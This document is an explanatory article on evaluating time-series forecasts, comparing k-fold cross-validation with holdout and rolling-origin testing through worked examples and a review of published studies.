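# Cross-validation for time series: when k-fold splitting beats time-ordered testing, and when it misleads

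## Measuring forecast error by splitting a time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as monthly sales or hourly temperatures. A forecasting model uses past values to estimate future ones. Its users need to know roughly how large its errors will be, but they cannot measure those errors until the future values are known. Instead, they usually split the existing series, fit the model to one part, use it to predict the rest, and compare the predictions with the actual values.

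Cross-validation, the standard method in much of statistics and machine learning, splits the data repeatedly so that every observation serves as test data at some point. Forecasters have more often tested only on the end of the series, because real forecasts are made without later data. The two methods can give quite different error estimates for the same model, and researchers still disagree about which to trust.

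### The error to estimate

Write D for a series observed up to time T. A model fitted to D gives a forecast ŷ of some later value y, and a loss function scores the miss. The usual choice is the squared error, (y − ŷ)². The quantity sought is the expected loss of that fitted model on future observations:

L(D) = E[ (y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h))² | D ]

Here h is the number of steps ahead, and the bar means that the observed data stay fixed while the future varies. Textbook definitions of prediction error treat the test case as an independent draw from the same population as the training data. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, objected that this definition does not fit time series, because later observations depend on earlier ones and the process that generates them may change. His target was the expected error on future data.

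The loss on D is a poor estimate of this quantity. A flexible model fits the noise in its training data as well as the real patterns, so it predicts that data better than it will predict later data.

L(D) is the true error of one particular fitted model. Its average over all the series that the same process might have produced describes the fitting method. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that cross-validation estimates this average better than it estimates L(D) for least-squares linear regression with independent observations and normally distributed noise. In that setting, the fitted model's true error depends only on its estimated coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the parts of the targets that the fit leaves unexplained. The coefficients and residuals are independent given the inputs, so a high cross-validation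 estimate carries no information about whether this particular fit turned out badly. The same is true of a single split into training and test data. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer either k-fold or time-ordered testing for time series, and its proof requires independent observations in any case.

### One short series, split three ways

Take twelve values, observed at times 1 to 12:

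5, 7, 6, 8, 9, 7, 6, 4, 5, 7, 8, 6

Suppose a model predicts each value in a series from the two values before it, called lags. A model whose only inputs are lags is purely autoregressive. Each value that has two predecessors becomes one row of an ordinary regression table, with its lags as the inputs and the value itself as the target. Twelve values give ten rows, numbered here by the time of the target.

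| Time t | Input y(t−2) | Input y(t−1) | Target y(t) | Shuffled k-fold, k = 5 | Last-block holdout | Rolling-origin evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | part B | train | train in all splits |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | part D | train | train in all splits |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | part C | train | train in all splits |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 | part A | train | train in all splits |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | 6 | part B | train | train in all splits |
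| 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | part E | train | test in split 1, then train |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | part E | train | test in split 2, then train |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | part D | test | test in split 3, then train |
| 11 | 5 | 7 | 8 | part A | test | test in split 4, then train |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 6 | part C | test | test in split 5 |

K-fold cross-validation divides the rows into k parts, fits a model to all but one part, tests it on the part left out, repeats this for every part, and averages the errors. The shuffled version, shown in the table, assigns rows to parts at random. To test on part A, which contains rows 6 and 11, the model trains on rows 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12. Five of those rows come later than row 6, and the target of row 6, the value 7, is also an input in rows 7 and 8. Over the whole procedure, each row is used once for testing and four times for training.

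Last-block holdout makes one cut. The model trains on rows 3 to 9, and rows 10 to 12 test it.

Rolling-origin evaluation cuts the series at several points, moving forward in time. The model first trains on rows 3 to 7 and predicts row 8. Row 8 then joins the training set, the model predicts row 9, and so on to the end. The training window can grow, as here, or keep a fixed length by dropping its oldest rows. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of combined forecasts, uses a growing window, partly to accommodate short series. Schnaubelt used the term "rolling-origin evaluation" for a version that tests on all the remaining data after each cut, so the latest observations are used for testing several times.

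A crude model that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average of its training targets shows how far the results can diverge. Its mean squared error on this series is 2.85 under the shuffled five-fold split, 0.99 under last-block holdout and 3.21 under rolling-origin evaluation. The targets in the three holdout rows happen to be close to the average of the earlier ones, whereas the rolling procedure also tests on the sudden low value at time 8, which accounts for almost two thirds of its total squared error. Much of the difference is due to chance because there are so few test rows.

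### Autocorrelation, stationarity and horizon

Shuffling is harmless when the rows have nothing to do with one another. The rows of a time series usually do, and the simplest model of their connection is the first-order autoregression:

y(t) = φ·y(t−1) + ε(t)

Each value is a fraction φ of the one before it plus a random shock ε(t), which has mean zero and variance σ². For the moment, take the shocks to be independent of one another. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives the form that Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, used in his argument against k-fold:

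y(t) = ε(t) + φ·ε(t−1) + φ²·ε(t−2) + …

So each value is a weighted sum of all the shocks up to its date, and neighbouring values share most of those shocks. Autocorrelation, the correlation between values of one series at different times, measures this overlap. For values m steps apart, it equals φ to the power m. If φ is 0.8, the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours, 0.33 between values five steps apart and 0.11 between values ten steps apart.

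A series is stationary when its mean, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time. The first-order autoregression can be stationary only if φ lies strictly between −1 and 1, because otherwise old shocks do not fade. When it is stationary, its variance is σ²/(1 − φ²). If φ equals 1, each shock stays in the series permanently and, from any fixed starting point, the variance grows without limit. A lasting change in the process itself, called drift, also makes a series non-stationary. Schnaubelt simulated drift by varying the mean, the coefficients or the variance of the shocks over time.

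Stationarity and independence are different properties. With φ at 0.8, the series is stationary but strongly autocorrelated. A procedure that handles dependence between neighbouring observations may still fail under drift, when old and new observations follow different rules.

The horizon is the number of steps ahead being forecast. In the first-order autoregression, the best forecast at horizon h, in squared error, is φ to the power h times the last observed value. With φ known and equal to 0.8, its expected squared error is σ² at one step, 1.64σ² at two and 2.05σ² at three, and it rises towards the variance of the series, 2.78σ², as the horizon grows. An error figure therefore means little without its horizon, and the test has to use the same horizon as the model will in practice. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019), in *lassopack*, a paper on a set of programs for the statistics package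 Stata, include the horizon in their rolling scheme. At a horizon of one step, the model trains on observations 1 to 3 and is tested on observation 4. At two steps, it is tested on observation 5 instead. A two-step forecast cannot use the column y(t−1) in the lag table, because that value is still unknown when the forecast is made.

### Bias and variance of an error estimate

The three figures for the crude model, 2.85, 0.99 and 3.21, are estimates, which can be wrong because of bias or variance. An estimate's bias is its average difference from the true error over many samples from the same process. Its variance measures how much it scatters from sample to sample.

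If the true expected error is 10, a procedure that returns 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 on three different samples is precise but biased downwards by 2. Another that returns 6, 10 and 14 is unbiased because it is right on average, but a single run can miss by 4. The mean squared miss, which equals the squared bias plus the variance, is about 4 for the biased procedure and 10.7 for the unbiased one. A forecaster normally has one series and gets one run, so a small bias can be worth accepting for a large reduction in variance.

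Part of the bias comes from the size of the training set. In *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, Arlot and Celisse (2009) state that, for independent data, the expected value of the estimate is the true error of a model fitted to as many observations as each training set contains. Since a model usually improves with more data, the estimate tends to be too high. If the averaging model averages n independent values with variance σ², its expected squared error on a new value is σ²(1 + 1/n), where the second term comes from the error in the average itself. Fitted to all ten rows, the model has an expected error of 1.100σ². The expected estimate is 1.125σ² for five-fold cross-validation, which trains on eight rows, and 1.143σ² for the holdout, which trains on seven. For the rolling procedure, which trains on five to nine, it is 1.149σ² on average. All of them overstate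 the error, by between 2 and 4.5 percent. Dependence between rows can have the opposite effect. The test error comes out too low if the training rows leak information about the test row that nobody would have when making a real forecast.

The variance depends heavily on the number of tests. If squared errors were independent, an average over ten of them would scatter about 45 percent less than an average over three. K-fold achieves only part of that reduction, because its models share most of their training data and every observation is used for both training and testing, which leaves the errors in different parts correlated. Bates and colleagues showed how much this can matter in a simulation with 90 independent observations and 1,000 input variables. Intervals computed in the usual way from tenfold cross-validation missed the true error 31 percent of the time instead of the intended 10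 percent, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) had already described cross-validation as nearly unbiased but often highly variable compared with the bootstrap, a family of methods that resample the data with replacement. K-fold's variance is low only relative to that of a small holdout.

### Where k-fold came from

The plain holdout is the oldest of these procedures. Arlot and Celisse traced it to Larson's 1931 work in psychology. Larson had noticed that a prediction rule looks too accurate when tested on the data used to build it. Stone and Allen in 1974 and Geisser in 1975 independently introduced leave-one-out cross-validation, which uses each observation in turn as the whole test set and so requires one fit per observation. Geisser proposed k-fold to reduce computation, since it requires only k fits.

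He had reasons besides computing time. Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, argued that statistics wrongly emphasised statements about parameters and should focus on statements about observable things. Scoring a model by its predictions of actual data points fits this view. At first, statisticians used such methods only to estimate the error of a given rule. The idea of using cross-validated errors to choose between models arose in discussions around 1973 and 1974, and Stone was the first to study it.

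All of this work assumed independent observations because cross-validation uses the test rows as a stand-in for new data. Arlot and Celisse explained that this requires the test rows to follow the same distribution as the training rows and to be independent of them. When both conditions hold, it makes no difference whether a test row comes from the existing sample or is collected later, and the order of the rows is irrelevant. Autocorrelation makes the rows dependent, and drift changes their distribution over time.

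### The dispute

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross validation for time series predictor evaluation*, observed that forecasters usually reserve the end of the series for testing, which avoids the theoretical problems of cross-validation but leaves part of the data unused. Machine learning practitioners often cross-validate on such series anyway, paying little attention to the assumptions this violates.

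K-fold is attractive because it tests on more rows. In the lag table it tests on all ten, compared with five for the rolling procedure and three for the holdout. In their survey in *Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) say that this makes its estimate of the error more precise, and that a holdout's waste of data matters most when data are scarce. They also call the use of future values to predict the past "intuitively problematic". In the lag table, the shuffled procedure tests nine of the ten rows with a model trained on at least one later row.

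Many applied researchers consider that disqualifying. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), which includes a case study of COVID-19 in Ontario, rejects random cross-validation for ordered surveillance data for that reason. It instead uses twelve growing training windows, each followed by a twelve-week test. *The cost of ensembling* likewise describes rolling-origin evaluation as the approach most widely considered appropriate. Other researchers compromise by keeping k-fold but testing on unbroken stretches of time, sometimes with a gap on either side.

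Yet training on later rows does not always make an error estimate unreliable. *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) defended standard k-fold for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated. Lusompa replied in 2025 that some bias remains in finite samples, even when the errors have an expected value of zero given everything that came before, though under general conditions it vanishes as the series grows. The two sides therefore differ partly over how much error the later training rows introduce, and whether the extra test rows remove more than that in noise.

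## The case for k-fold cross-validation

The case for k-fold starts with the complaint that a last-block holdout wastes data. A further weakness, which Bergmeir and Benítez pointed out in *On the use of cross validation for time series predictor evaluation*, is that the test block may have features that the rest of the series lacks. Bergmeir's doctoral thesis, *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (2013), reprints the paper in full.

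Bergmeir and Benítez also answered two common arguments for testing on the end of the series. Some forecasters hold that the last block matters most because it most resembles the future. They replied that the model itself should then reflect this, for example by giving recent rows more weight. They added that when a series is changing, the last block may differ from both the training data and the future, so a holdout can mislead too. Other forecasters worry that k-fold requires a stationary series. But a model with a fixed set of lags already assumes a stable relation between each value and its lags, so k-fold requires little more than the model does. This reply about stationarity is weaker than it seems, because forecasters often fit such models to series that drift a little and need the test to measure how much the drift increases their forecast error.

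The defenders recommend k-fold for only some forecasting models. Removing a test fold from the middle of a series leaves a gap in the training data. The gap does no harm in a lag table, because the remaining rows are still complete. Exponential smoothing, which updates a running average one value at a time, cannot easily skip a gap, and neither can models that use past shocks as inputs. In *cross validation for time series* (R-bloggers, 2016), reposted from his own blog, Hyndman announced a k-fold function for autoregressive models in his forecasting software and wrote that the method "does work for autoregressions", including many machine learning models. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo had already made the claim for the usual machine learning set-up in *A Note on the Validity of Cross-Validation for Evaluating Time Series Prediction* (2015). They named no condition in the abstract, but in the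 2018 version, whose proof Lusompa disputes, they named uncorrelated errors as a condition.

### The gain from more test points

The precision of an estimated mean squared error depends on how many test errors it averages. Suppose we have 200 rows of data and a model whose forecast errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 1. Its true mean squared error is 1. Each squared error has variance 2, so the average of n of them has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of √(2/n).

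| Procedure | Test points | Standard error | Range of 95% of estimates | Training rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-block holdout | 40 | 0.22 | 0.61 to 1.48 | 160 |
| Rolling-origin evaluation over the last 100 rows | 100 | 0.14 | 0.74 to 1.30 | 100 to 199 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 200 | 0.10 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 160 |

A forecaster who reserves a fifth of the data for a holdout would need 1,000 rows to match the precision of k-fold on 200.

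The size of the training set has a much smaller effect. For a model with p estimated coefficients, m training rows and a shock variance of 1, the earlier formula for the averaging model becomes

expected error ≈ 1 + p/m

The forecaster wants to estimate the expected error of a model fitted to all 200 rows, which is 1.025 with five coefficients. Five-fold cross-validation and the holdout both train on 160 rows, so their estimates average 1.031. The rolling evaluation averages 1.035 because its early models have less data. The biases are 0.006 for the first two methods and 0.010 for the rolling evaluation, far below the standard errors. Even with 20 coefficients, the bias is only 0.025 for five-fold cross-validation and 0.039 for the rolling evaluation.

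This calculation assumes that k-fold has no leak, but it also shows how large a leak would cancel the gain. The mean squared miss is 0.02 for the rolling evaluation and 0.01 for k-fold, almost all of it variance. K-fold loses its advantage if a leak lowers its estimate by the square root of the difference, which is 0.10, or 10 percent of the true error. The threshold is 20 percent when k-fold is compared with the holdout.

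The thresholds shrink as the series grows. With 20,000 rows split in the same proportions, they are 1 percent and 2 percent, because every procedure then has plenty of test points. Precision is therefore the strongest reason to use k-fold when the series is short.

### Correlated errors

The formula √(2/n) counts every test point as a fresh piece of evidence. If squared errors are autocorrelated, n test points carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, known as the effective sample size:

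n(eff) = n / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/n) ρ(j)]

The sum runs over j from 1 to n − 1, and ρ(j) is the correlation between squared errors j steps apart.

Forecasts more than one step ahead produce such correlation even when the model is perfect. In the first-order autoregression with φ at 0.8, the error of a three-step forecast is

ε(t) + 0.8·ε(t−1) + 0.64·ε(t−2)

The next three-step error contains two of the same shocks. Neighbouring errors therefore have a correlation of 0.64, and errors two steps apart have a correlation of 0.31. If the errors are Gaussian, the correlations between squared errors are the squares of these values, 0.41 and 0.10. The bracket in the formula is then about 2, so 200 test points give only as much information as about 100 independent ones. As fractions of the true error, the standard errors rise to 0.31 for the holdout, 0.20 for the rolling evaluation and 0.14 for k-fold.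 All three rise by about the same factor, so k-fold's relative advantage is nearly unchanged.

Slow alternation between calm and turbulent periods reduces precision more. Suppose the correlation between squared errors is 0.9 at one step, 0.81 at two and so on. The 200 test points of k-fold are then equivalent to about 11 independent points, the 100 of the rolling evaluation to about 6 and the 40 of the holdout to about 3. K-fold's standard error is still about half the holdout's, but it is now more than 0.4. The alternation also produces more extreme errors than a Gaussian distribution does, which further raises the variance of the squared errors.

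### Shared training data and the error bar

Bergmeir and Benítez overstated the evidence when they described the errors from the k parts as "k independent realizations" of the error measure. In five-fold cross-validation, any two of the fitted models share three quarters of their training rows, and one outlier affects four of the five models.

For a small, stable model, the overlap makes the usual standard error only slightly too small. If the model predicts the average of its training values, leave-one-out cross-validation on 200 independent Gaussian values has an exact standard error of 0.1008, while the formula gives 0.1000. The gap can be far larger when there are many inputs for each observation. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 1,000 inputs, the usual intervals were much too narrow.

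The forecaster cannot tell from a single run how much the overlap matters. Let V be the variance of the squared error on one row, A the covariance between the squared errors of two rows in the same part, and B the covariance for two rows in different parts. For five parts of 40 independent rows each, the variance of the k-fold estimate is

(V + 39·A + 160·B) / 200

The usual error bar is calculated with A and B set to zero. But B has 160 times the weight of V, so even a tiny covariance can make up most of the variance. If A is zero and B is 1 percent of V, the variance is 2.6 times the usual estimate and the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.16.

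Estimating B from the same run does not work. The product of two squared errors from different parts has an expected value of B plus the square of the true mean, which is unknown. Substituting the square of the k-fold estimate does not solve this, because its expected value is the square of the true mean plus the variance that the forecaster is trying to find. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator based on one run is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Bates and colleagues developed nested cross-validation for independent observations. It repeats the whole procedure inside the training rows and compares the results with errors on the rows left out.

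The holdout has a simpler error bar because it tests only one fitted model. If the test errors are independent, we can calculate the uncertainty in that model's estimated error directly from their spread. K-fold often gives a steadier estimate with a less trustworthy error bar.

### The 2012 experiment

Early evidence did not favour k-fold. As Bergmeir recounts, Snijders compared blocked cross-validation with the last-block holdout in 1988, using basic linear methods. He found neither clearly better and recommended the holdout because it requires fitting the model only once.

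Bergmeir and Benítez ran a larger comparison. They set aside the last fifth of each series as an unknown future and estimated the error from the rest in six ways:

- shuffled five-fold cross-validation
- blocked five-fold cross-validation
- shuffled five-fold cross-validation without the training rows that overlap the test rows
- a last-block holdout
- a single test on the second of the five blocks
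- a single test on one randomly chosen part.

The two extra single tests helped to separate the effect of testing at the end from the effect of testing only once.

Bergmeir and Benítez made forecasts with a linear autoregression, the lasso (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients), a neural network and a support vector regression, which can fit curved relations. They used 40 simulated series with one to five relevant lags, another 40 with 10 to 30 lags, and 29 forecasting-competition series that had passed a test for stationarity. Nearly all the competition series were real measurements, such as tunnel traffic, airport delays and laser output. They made all forecasts one step ahead and did not refit the models during testing.

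If training on later rows made k-fold too optimistic, the error on the final fifth should have exceeded the k-fold estimate by more than it exceeded the holdout estimate. The table gives the median percentage by which the root mean squared error on the final fifth exceeded each estimate.

| Series | Shuffled five-fold | Blocked five-fold | Last-block holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated, 1 to 5 lags | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
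| 40 simulated, 10 to 30 lags | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 29 from competitions | 6.1 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

All the estimates were slightly too low, and the shuffled procedure was within 0.6 percentage points of the holdout in every group. With three other error measures, the sign and size of the differences varied, and Bergmeir and Benítez concluded that the choice of error measure seemed to matter more than the choice of procedure. They found no practical harm from dependence between the rows. They also found no difference between testing on the last block and on the second, which did not surprise them, because they had restricted the study to stationary series. The experiment therefore could not show how k-fold behaves under drift.

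The clearer difference was that the three procedures with a single test set generally gave more scattered results than the three that averaged over five. The statistical support for this was uneven. A test for unequal spread found a significant difference at the 5 percent level between shuffled k-fold and the holdout in five of twelve comparisons (three groups of series by four error measures), without correction for multiple comparisons. It found no significant difference between shuffled and blocked k-fold, where the smallest p-value was 0.31.

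The result is weak partly because the future error used to judge the estimates was also noisy. With 1,000 values, k-fold tests on about 800 rows, the holdout tests on 160, and the future error is measured on the final 200. The formula for independent Gaussian errors gives standard errors of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. The gap between an estimate and the measured future error includes the noise of both, so it scatters by about 0.11 for k-fold and 0.15 for the holdout. The k-fold estimate therefore looks only about a third better than the holdout estimate, although it is more than twice as precise.

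### Predicting direction

Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez (2014) studied forecasts of whether a series will rise or fall. Scoring a forecast only as right or wrong ignores the size of the error, so each test point gives less information and a short holdout becomes even noisier. They compared a holdout with blocked five-fold cross-validation, so they tested the value of averaging over many test points, not of shuffling.

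The researchers simulated 1,000 series at each of 13 lengths from 50 to 600 values, each from a third-order autoregression with new random coefficients. A forecast scored 1 if its direction was correct and −1 if it was wrong, and a model's score was the average. They estimated this score from the first 70 percent of each series and treated the remaining 30 percent as the future.

The version of the paper submitted in January 2013, which Bergmeir included in his thesis, gives results for series of 100 values. With a three-lag model, the k-fold estimate typically missed the future score by 0.182 and the holdout estimate by 0.276, a reduction of 34 percent. Models with one to five lags all gave similar figures. When the score also took account of the size of each movement, the reduction was 23 percent. For pairs of series that influence each other, a two-lag model gave typical misses of 0.216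 for k-fold and 0.313 for holdout. K-fold's advantage was largest in the shortest series.

Nearly all of the gain in the simple score comes from having more test points. In a series of 100 values, k-fold tests on about 70, the holdout tests on 14, and the future contains 30. If the outcomes are independent, the typical miss should be proportional to √(1/70 + 1/30) for k-fold and √(1/14 + 1/30) for the holdout. The ratio of the two is 0.67, close to the 0.66 found in the experiment.

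Bergmeir and his co-authors also applied the two procedures to quarterly British interest rates from 1965 to 2011. They compared a full model, which used the interest rate, inflation and economic growth, with two smaller models that each left out either inflation or growth. The full model and the one without inflation got identical scores on the holdout but different scores under k-fold. K-fold therefore gave a finer comparison, but its ranking was not necessarily correct, because this part of the study had no later data to check it against. The interest rate also passed the stationarity test only at the 10 percent level, and its last years were unusually stable. A forecaster who expected that stability to continue might have preferred the holdout, which tested the models on those years.

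### The 2018 simulation and the one-shot objection

Alongside their 2018 proof, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019), which reused the processes, describes them as a third-order autoregression, a process in which each value depends on the current and previous shock, and a seasonal autoregression with a 12-step cycle. K-fold gave more accurate estimates than testing on the end of the series, provided the forecasting model was correctly specified. Bergmeir and colleagues report that it also compared well with a version of k-fold that leaves out training rows dependent on the test data. Removing those rows makes the training and test data more nearly independent but leaves less data for fitting.

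Cerqueira and colleagues objected that the design of all these experiments favoured k-fold. The k-fold estimate averaged the errors from several tests, while the time-ordered estimate came from a single test on the last part of the series. Forecasters can also split the series at many dates and test on later data each time, as the forecasting researcher Tashman had recommended, so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one date. Cerqueira and colleagues later included such procedures in their own comparison.

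The evidence from 2012 and 2014 supports the objection. In the 2012 experiments, a single test on a random part or on the second block gave results about as scattered as those from the last-block holdout, even though in both cases the model trained on later rows. K-fold's advantage therefore came from averaging over more test rows. Bergmeir and Benítez left out the main procedures that repeat time-ordered tests because these refit the model at each date, and their experiments involved no refitting.

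A rolling-origin evaluation would have been a fairer comparison for k-fold than the holdout was. In the direction study, running one over the second half of the 70 available values would have given 35 test points instead of 14. By the same arithmetic, its typical miss would have been about 0.21, compared with 0.276 for the holdout and 0.182 for k-fold, if the smaller training sets did little harm.

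In the example with 200 rows and five coefficients, the rolling evaluation can also start earlier. Testing on the last 160 rows lowers its standard error to 0.11, but its first models then train on only 40 rows, which raises its average estimate to 1.051 and its bias to 0.026. Its typical error, combining bias and variance, is 0.115, compared with 0.100 for k-fold and 0.224 for the single holdout. The rolling evaluation therefore achieves almost nine tenths of k-fold's improvement over the holdout, without training on any data later than the rows being tested.

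Larger models need more training rows before testing can begin. A neural network with four lags and five hidden units, one of the configurations in the 2012 study, has 31 weights, and 40 rows are too few to fit them reliably. A forecaster would have to start testing much later in the series, leaving fewer test points, while five-fold cross-validation would still train every model on 160 rows. The case for k-fold is therefore strongest for flexible models on short, stationary series, although overlapping training data can also make its error bar least reliable for those models.

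## The case for testing only on later data

Rolling-origin evaluation is somewhat less precise than k-fold, but each of its tests repeats the task that the forecaster will face in practice. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) describes this as testing a solar power model much as its operators would use it, with regular retraining on everything recorded so far. The same restriction can apply to the steps before testing, as in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, where the researchers prepared the data, built the predictors and chose the model settings using only data from before each test period. This design does not itself expose the model to later information, though mistakes still can.

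Time-ordered tests also require no assumption about how a model's errors are correlated. Let e²(s) be the squared error of a model fitted to the m values up to date s and tested h steps later. If the series is stationary, those m values and the test value have the same joint distribution whatever the date, so for every s

E[e²(s)] = expected squared error, h steps ahead, of a model fitted to m observations

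This holds even if the model is wrong and its errors are strongly autocorrelated. The correlation makes an average over several tests noisier but does not bias it. K-fold has no such guarantee, so its defenders must assume a further condition, such as uncorrelated errors.

If the series is not stationary, the equation fails. The tests then show how well the method would have done on past dates, and it may do better or worse on future ones.

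### Models that need an unbroken series

Exponential smoothing corrects its estimate of the level of the series after each new value:

level(t) = level(t−1) + α·[y(t) − level(t−1)]

This example uses 120 months of sales to show the effect of a gap in the data. Each month's sales equal an underlying level plus a random shock with variance 1, and the level changes each month by a random step with variance 0.05. The forecast is the latest estimate of the level. The best smoothing weight, α, is 0.2, which gives an expected squared error of 1.25 one month ahead.

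Blocked five-fold cross-validation would remove 24 months from the middle of the series. The level keeps moving during those months, so the estimate from before the gap is out of date. The correct weight on the first value after the gap is 0.59. A program that joins the two ends and keeps α at 0.2 has an expected squared error of 2.02 on the second value after the gap, compared with 1.64 for the correct weight. Because the program sets α by minimising such errors, the gap also distorts the fit.

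Models that use past shocks as inputs have the same difficulty, because the program has to compute each shock from the one before it. Recurrent neural networks have it too, because they carry an internal state from each value to the next.

Holes in the training data are a practical obstacle for exponential smoothing, but they do not rule out k-fold in principle. Some software can adjust the weight after missing values, and a forecaster can also run the smoothing through the whole series and ignore the test months only when choosing α. Time-ordered testing avoids the problem because the training data are always one unbroken stretch.

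### Tashman's argument for several dividing dates

Tashman (2000) observed that forecasting researchers had considered which series and error measures to use but had never formally analysed how to run the test. This made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare. For a single series, he recommended moving the forecast origin (the last date whose value the forecaster knows), re-estimating the model's coefficients and using several test periods. He also found that few forecasting programs implemented such tests adequately. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, note that the moving-origin design is also called "time series cross-validation" and "prequential evaluation".

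A moving origin gives many more forecasts from the same test data. A single cut before the last 12 months gives one forecast at each horizon from one to 12 months. Moving the origin forward one month at a time gives 12 forecasts one month ahead, 11 two months ahead and so on, 78 in all. Only one of these is 12 months ahead, so testing a long horizon requires a longer test period.

A moving origin also lets forecasters measure error separately at each horizon. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an independent shock, and the best forecast is the last known value. If the shocks have variance σ², the expected squared error is σ² at one month and 12σ² at 12 months. A single cut that averages over the whole year gives 6.5σ², which is probably not the error at any horizon the forecaster cares about. The best model can also depend on the horizon. *Sliding simulation* proposed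 choosing the model for each horizon by its accuracy on later data at that horizon. On 111 series from the M-Competition, an early forecasting contest, this beat the contest's best method by a large margin.

Repeated holdout, which Cerqueira and colleagues describe, spreads the tests over randomly chosen dates, so that no single boom or recession decides the result. With 120 months of data, a forecaster might train on 72 months and test on the next 12, which leaves 37 possible dates for dividing training data from test data. Random dates also keep short tests from always falling in the same season, as three-month tests would if they always started in January. But the most recent data get little weight. The last month appears in only one of the 37 possible tests, while each month from the 84th to the 109th appears in 12.

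### How the design changes the error being measured

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists four settings of a rolling-origin evaluation: the length of the test set, the forecast horizon, the number of steps between origins, and whether the training window grows or slides. The forecaster must also decide how often to refit the model.

The sales example shows how much these settings matter. Suppose the forecast is the average of the training values, and the last 60 months are the test data.

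| Training window | Refitting | Horizon | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, 12 months | monthly | 1 month | 1.31 |
| Sliding, 60 months | monthly | 1 month | 2.04 |
| Growing, 60 to 119 months | monthly | 1 month | 2.53 |
| Sliding, 12 months | yearly | 1 to 12 months after the fit | 1.58 |
| Sliding, 12 months | monthly | 3 months | 1.41 |

All five figures are correct, but they describe different forecasting methods.

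Testing with a sliding window measures the error at one training size, while testing with a growing window averages it over many sizes. Here the long windows do badly because the level of sales moves, so old sales predict it poorly. If the level stayed fixed, the order would reverse, with errors of 1.08 for the 12-month window, 1.02 for the 60-month window and 1.01 for the growing window.

The test should use the same kind of window as the final model. In the example, a model that averages all 120 months has an expected error of 3.03, and even a growing-window test underestimates it. Most practitioners use a growing window, according to *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025). After a lasting change in the series, a sliding window may be better. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (2010), a Bank of England working paper, concluded that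 forecasters should prefer methods that give old data less weight, because monitoring for breaks brought little benefit.

Tashman distinguished between updating a model (giving it new values as inputs) and recalibrating it (estimating its coefficients again). An autoregressive model can use last month's sales as an input while keeping coefficients from a year ago. For the averaging model the two are the same, so refitting only once a year means forecasting from older data, which raises the error from 1.31 to 1.58.

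Retraining less often may have little effect on more flexible models. Zanotti tested ten machine learning models, each trained on many series at once, on 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Each test lasted a year, with retraining schedules ranging from weekly to never. For nearly all the models, the schedule barely changed the accuracy of single-value forecasts. Forecasts of the range of likely sales were more sensitive, and on the Walmart data they got worse as retraining became rarer. Zanotti attributes the steady accuracy to stable demand, so the result gives little reason to skip retraining when a series is changing.

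**Test length.** A short test may cover only part of the year. Suppose the shocks to sales had variance 4 in November and December and 1 in other months. They would add 3 to the average squared error in a test from October to December, 1 from April to June and 1.5 over the full year. Zanotti used a one-year test period so that the result would not depend on any one season, and *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* also recommends holding out a full year.

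A forecast for June made in March cannot use sales from April or May, so the training data must end in March. For a forecast h steps ahead, the forecaster leaves a gap by dropping the last h − 1 observations before the test point. *Essays in Time-Series Forecasting* (Staněk, 2024) gives this as the way to adapt the standard rolling scheme to longer horizons. Without the gap, the model in the example would average the 12 months up to May, and the measured error would be 1.31, which is the error of a one-month forecast. The true error three months ahead is 1.41.

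### What time order costs

The first stretch of data, half the series in the sales example, never serves as test data. Starting the tests earlier shortens this stretch, but it also raises the error estimate for models with many seasonal terms, because the early tests use models fitted to little data. Suppose that sales have a fixed average for each calendar month, that the shocks again have variance 1 and that the model estimates the 12 averages from past years. With k past years, its expected squared error is 1 + 1/k, which is 1.10 after ten years. A rolling evaluation that starts in the third year averages 1.23, which is 12 percent too high. One that starts in the sixth year is only 4.5 percent too high, but it has 60 test months instead of 96.

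A few unusual months can also dominate the result. Suppose a model's squared error is normally about 1.3 but rises to 25 during a three-month crisis. In a 60-month test, the average is 2.5, and the crisis accounts for half the total error. A 12-month test gives 7.2 if it includes the crisis and 1.3 if it does not. K-fold would dilute the crisis by testing on all 120 months, giving an average of 1.9. The most useful figure depends on how often such crises will happen, which cannot be determined by splitting one series differently.

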